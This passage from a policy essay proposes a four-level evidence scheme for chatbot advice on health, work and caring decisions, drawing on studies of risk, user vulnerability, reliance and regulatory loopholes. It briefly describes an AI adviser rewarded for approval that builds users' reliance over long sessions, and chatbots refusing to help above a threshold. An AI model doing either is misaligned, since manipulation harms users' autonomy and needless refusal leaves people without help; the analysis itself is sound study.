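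Other proposals fill some of these gaps. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for AI advice in industrial plants, takes account of how much authority a system has, because a recommendation that is acceptable from one system may be unacceptable from another with more power to act. A system must pass each of the framework's main tests, so a good result on one can't make up for failing another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) has three tiers for AI models that grade the work of medical AI. Only the highest tier, for models whose output may influence patient care, requires an assessment in real clinical settings.

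### Setting the level

The four-level scheme below is new, and nobody has tried it. It takes the general idea of rising evidence requirements from Bouzoukas and the separate gates from *ADMITBench*. The levels, the adjustments and most of the requirements are proposals based on the arguments in earlier sections.

The starting level depends on the harm that following wrong advice could plausibly do, to the user or anyone else, and on whether that harm can be undone. Advice starts at level 1 if the harm would soon pass, and at level 2 if the mistake would be costly but recoverable, such as a tax penalty. Lasting harm, such as the loss of a career, puts it at level 3, and death or permanent disability puts it at level 4.

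The level falls by one if something is likely to stop wrong advice before it does harm, such as an easy check by users or a person with independent information who makes the decision. The developer has to show that the check works in practice. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. The level can't fall by more than one, and good record-keeping doesn't lower it, as it does in Canada's scheme.

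If more than a million people a year (an arbitrary cutoff) are likely to act on a system's advice about one kind of question, the testing and monitoring requirements move up one level. The other requirements stay the same, because having more users makes testing more worthwhile but doesn't change the action threshold.

The level determines how strong the evidence must be that the advice is good enough. What counts as good enough still depends on the action threshold and on whom else the user could ask.

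A separate rating, from 1 to 4, measures how important a decision is to the user's own life and applies only to the last column of the table. It adds requirements on how the system behaves instead of limiting whom people may ask for advice. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Testing | Check of individual answers | What users are told | Monitoring after release | Redress | How advice is given (rated separately) |
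|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's own tests on typical questions | None | That the adviser is an AI | Users can report bad answers | Developer corrects reported errors | No hidden commercial interest in the user's choice |
| 2 | Fresh questions; published error rates for different groups of users | Source shown beside the advice | How often advice on such questions is wrong | Developer checks regular samples of conversations | A person answers complaints | System asks what the user wants before recommending anything |
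| 3 | Outside testers; a trial with real users | System asks for facts that could reverse its advice and suggests a check before acting | What could make this answer wrong, and how serious that would be | Follow-up of consenting users | Access to the full record; compensation if the system fell short of its published standard | System separates facts from values and states the values behind its recommendation |
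| 4 | A trial of outcomes, compared with what users would otherwise do; outside approval for this use | Qualified person confirms before an irreversible step, unless waiting is more dangerous | Whether anyone has approved this use, and who can help now | Reports of serious harm to an outside body that can suspend the use | Compensation without proof of fault | Outside tests of whether the system's leanings change users' choices |

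The qualified person at level 4 should go if a trial shows that the reviews make outcomes worse, as a careless reviewer can.

### The three questions under the scheme

Advice about which antihistamine causes the least drowsiness is at level 1 for most people. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so a popular chatbot would probably advise more than a million users on hay fever and need level 2 testing. A lorry driver's question starts at level 4, because a driver who falls asleep at the wheel could kill someone, and falls to level 3 if drivers reliably check the label. The driver may type the same words as someone who won't be driving, so the chatbot has to find out whether the user will be driving before it recommends a tablet.

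Advice to stop a blood thinner starts at level 4, because stopping can lead to a stroke that kills or disables the patient. If her dentist will make the decision with her records in front of him, the advice falls to level 3. If she has no dentist or doctor to ask, the advice stays at level 4, and a qualified person must confirm it before she acts on it. Patients with no one to ask therefore face the strictest requirement and are the least able to meet it.

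Part of the answer is to set the level by the specific advice as well as the topic. Telling her to keep taking her tablets until she can reach a pharmacist or dentist is less risky than telling her to stop, so that advice could be at level 2 and she could have it straight away. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance under level 1 rules, but would need to meet level 4 before telling him that the pain was nothing to worry about. But some patients should stop their blood thinner, and if one of them can't reach anyone who could confirm it, the scheme will have kept good advice from her.

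If the chatbot wrongly tells the carer that her employer must give her six months' leave, she could lose a job she meant to return to. That part of her question is at level 3, or level 2 if the chatbot shows her the relevant clause and people in her position do read it. Whether to leave is also at level 3, but much of the testing doesn't fit because there may be no right answer. The last column matters more here, since her decision is at level 4 for its importance to her own life, and outside testers must therefore find out whether the chatbot's leanings affect what carers decide.

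It is reasonable to demand this of a chatbot, even though her sister can give the same advice without any testing, because the chatbot advises a million carers. Deciding what to do if the tests find an effect is harder, since good advice also changes people's minds. The testers would have to judge whether people changed their minds for reasons they still accept later, and no established test does that.

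A developer also cannot always tell which decisions are important in a user's life. A question about what to eat may be trivial to one user and a religious duty to another. Users should therefore be able to raise the rating by telling the chatbot that a decision matters to them. They should also be able to ask for a straight opinion, which the scheme allows as long as the chatbot states the values behind it.

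### When the chatbot can't see the stakes

The lorry driver's case may be common. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI model rated the safety of the answers. Where users had revealed something about their health or circumstances in earlier conversations, it rated the answers again with that information. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk.

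Ratings of fitness and lifestyle advice changed most, with the share rated high-risk rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. This makes sense because heavy lifting is fine for most people but dangerous soon after some operations. These figures are an AI's ratings of risk, not counts of injuries, and the AI may overestimate the danger when it has just read a list of someone's illnesses. Even so, a scheme that set levels by topic alone would put a lot of dangerous advice at level 1.

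The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask about facts that could make its advice dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 people with hay fever drives for a living, and answering a question about driving takes five seconds. Finding that driver would take up about 83 minutes of the other 999 people's time in total, which seems reasonable when the possible harm is a fatal crash. But if the chatbot asked about 20 rare dangers, many people would stop answering. It should ask only about facts that are reasonably common or would make its advice very dangerous.

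Asking users about themselves won't reveal everything. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate health and financial advice from three leading chatbots for invented users. The same advice scored 5 out of 7 when the rating model had no information about the user, but 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question didn't close the gap, even when professionals chose the facts they considered most relevant to safety.

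Some people also avoid stating the most important fact. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. Instructions written with teenagers in mind cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

Developers should test advice on many kinds of users, including vulnerable ones, and set the required level of evidence for the people likely to ask rather than for an average person. A chatbot could also use what the user has already told it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in the high-risk cases they examined, the user's history usually already contained the information needed to avoid harm. They warn that safety checks based on personal profiles could enable surveillance, and suggest keeping the profiles on the user's device, letting them expire or giving the user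 control over them.

### When small pieces of advice add up

Suppose the carer never asks whether to give up her job. In March she asks whether to turn down a training course, in May whether to stop seeing a colleague who wears her out, and in July whether to let a promotion go to someone else. Each question is at level 1 or 2, but by the autumn she has already given up much of her career. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that one distorted belief or value may seem harmless, but acting on it changes the situations a person meets next, so the effects can compound without the person noticing.

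Reliance itself can grow in the same way. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the share of a person's behaviour that follows an adviser. If that share is r now, it becomes:

(1 − d)r + h(1 − r)

Here h is how strongly a message builds reliance and d is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose h is 0.05, d is 0.02, and she starts by following the chatbot in 10% of what she does. After 20 messages, the share is 57%, and it eventually levels off at about 71%.

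An adviser rewarded for approval in each exchange may do best by building up reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough for this to increase its total reward. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 exchanges, but never in sessions of 15. A developer that tested only shorter sessions would miss the problem. Limiting the adviser's influence or frequently resetting its memory can help, but can't undo the effects of advice the person has already followed.

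The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that the person either follows the adviser's recommendation or does what she would have done anyway, and never uses the advice to form her own plan. More reliance isn't always bad. Oberman gives the example of someone who follows an assistant's driving directions for a year and can no longer work out the route alone. Sharma and colleagues don't consider it a loss of control when someone with satellite navigation forgets how to steer by the stars. Losing a skill matters only if the person still needs it to understand her situation and act on her own values.

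Some evidence suggests that effects like these develop over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), how competent people thought an AI was and how close they felt to it depended more on sustained use than on personalisation. Seeking advice from AI could also affect people's stated willingness to seek it from others.

A developer could deal with accumulation by grouping conversations on the same subject and applying the level set for the largest decision they might add up to. By May, the carer's questions would count as questions about her career. Every few months, the chatbot could also show her which way its advice had leaned and ask if that was what she wanted. Both measures need a memory of past conversations, which conflicts with Oberman's resets. A possible compromise is to let the chatbot remember her circumstances but not train it to win her approval over months of use, though nobody has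 shown that this would be enough.

### When developers choose their own level

A lower level costs less to meet, so developers have a reason to claim one. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The others may have broken the law or decided that it didn't apply to them, and an outsider can't tell which. Gerchick et al. (2025) found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

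Rules based on a product's declared purpose have the same weakness. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) point out that European law treats a wooden stick as a food accessory in an ice lolly but as a medical device if the maker intends it for holding down a patient's tongue. They also cite a finding that none of the 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024 was approved by medical device regulators in the EU, the US or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts.

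OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* suggests this wording was plausibly an attempt to stay outside the definition of a medical device, but adds that a company's own statement of purpose isn't enough to escape FDA regulation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes products that stay in a "wellness" category to avoid strict rules but are advertised as "clinical-grade".

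Some misclassifications are honest mistakes. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), people who tried to classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act often struggled when a system had many functions, and a general chatbot has more than almost any other system.

It would be better to set levels by what people actually ask and what they do with the answers. An outside body could examine a random sample of conversations, with personal details removed, and raise the level where a developer had set it too low. Developers might respond by refusing to discuss anything above level 2, so the same body should also count refusals that leave people without useful help and publish the counts beside the error rates.

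### Boundaries and updates

Any boundary between levels gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and doing so can make their advice worse. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that a chatbot offering general information about strokes may escape European medical device rules, while one that tailors its answers to a patient may not. A developer could therefore avoid regulation by making its chatbot ignore a patient's other illnesses, which it needs to consider to advise her safely. In the four-level scheme, a developer might similarly replace "stop taking your tablets" with "many patients stop taking their tablets".

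The level should therefore depend on what a typical user would do after reading the answer, however it is worded. Developers could test this by asking people what they would do next. Increasing the amount of testing gradually within each level as more people act on the advice would also help, because a developer would then gain little by keeping its estimate of users just under a million.

Updates are another difficulty, because the evidence concerns a model that people may no longer be using. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. They can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is safer. Vardi and Sedoc's reliance certificates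 may not carry over to an updated model either, since the same recommendation can get a different certificate from a different model.

A rule that required developers to produce all the evidence again after any change would discourage them from fixing faults. The EU's amended AI Act creates a milder version of this problem. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that high-risk systems on the market before the new deadlines must meet the full requirements only if their design changes significantly. A company with an old, flawed system may therefore prefer not to fix it.

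Re-testing could instead depend on the level. After every update, the developer would repeat its written tests. At level 3 and above, it would also give the new version to a random group of users while the rest kept the old one, then compare the advice. It would need about 3,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. Marking them all would take doctors around 630 hours at five minutes each, which a large company could afford. At level 4, the old version would stay in use for the approved purpose until the new one had passed, unless the update fixed a known danger.

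### Who would pay

At level 1, the developer pays for tests it would probably run anyway, and users bear the small losses from mistakes. At level 2, the developer also pays for fresh test questions, people to mark the answers, and staff to respond to complaints. Customers probably cover some of this cost through higher prices.

At level 3, the outside testers' pay must not depend on the developer's goodwill, so developers should pay into a common fund that chooses the testers. Users spend time answering questions and making checks. At level 4, the developer pays for the outcome trial and insures against claims, while the clinic or health service provides the professional who confirms the advice. If that professional's time is already scarce, other patients wait longer.

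These costs favour large companies. A £2 million trial costs £2 per user for a chatbot with a million users, but £2,000 per user for a charity's chatbot with 1,000. Bouzoukas suggests shared test questions and templates to help small developers. Williams gives a precedent from law, where researchers and lawyers developed common methods for measuring how well software finds the relevant documents in a lawsuit, and courts have accepted such evidence for over a decade. That task was easier because the set of documents was fixed and people could label a sample at reasonable cost. But public money could pay for similar shared tests of advice on benefits, debt or common medicines, and charities could use the results without running their own trials.

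Strict requirements also harm people who go without advice while a developer gathers evidence, or because no developer thinks the evidence is worth paying for. A patient on a blood thinner who has nobody to call might benefit more from a public service that could confirm the chatbot's advice than from a lower standard for the chatbot.
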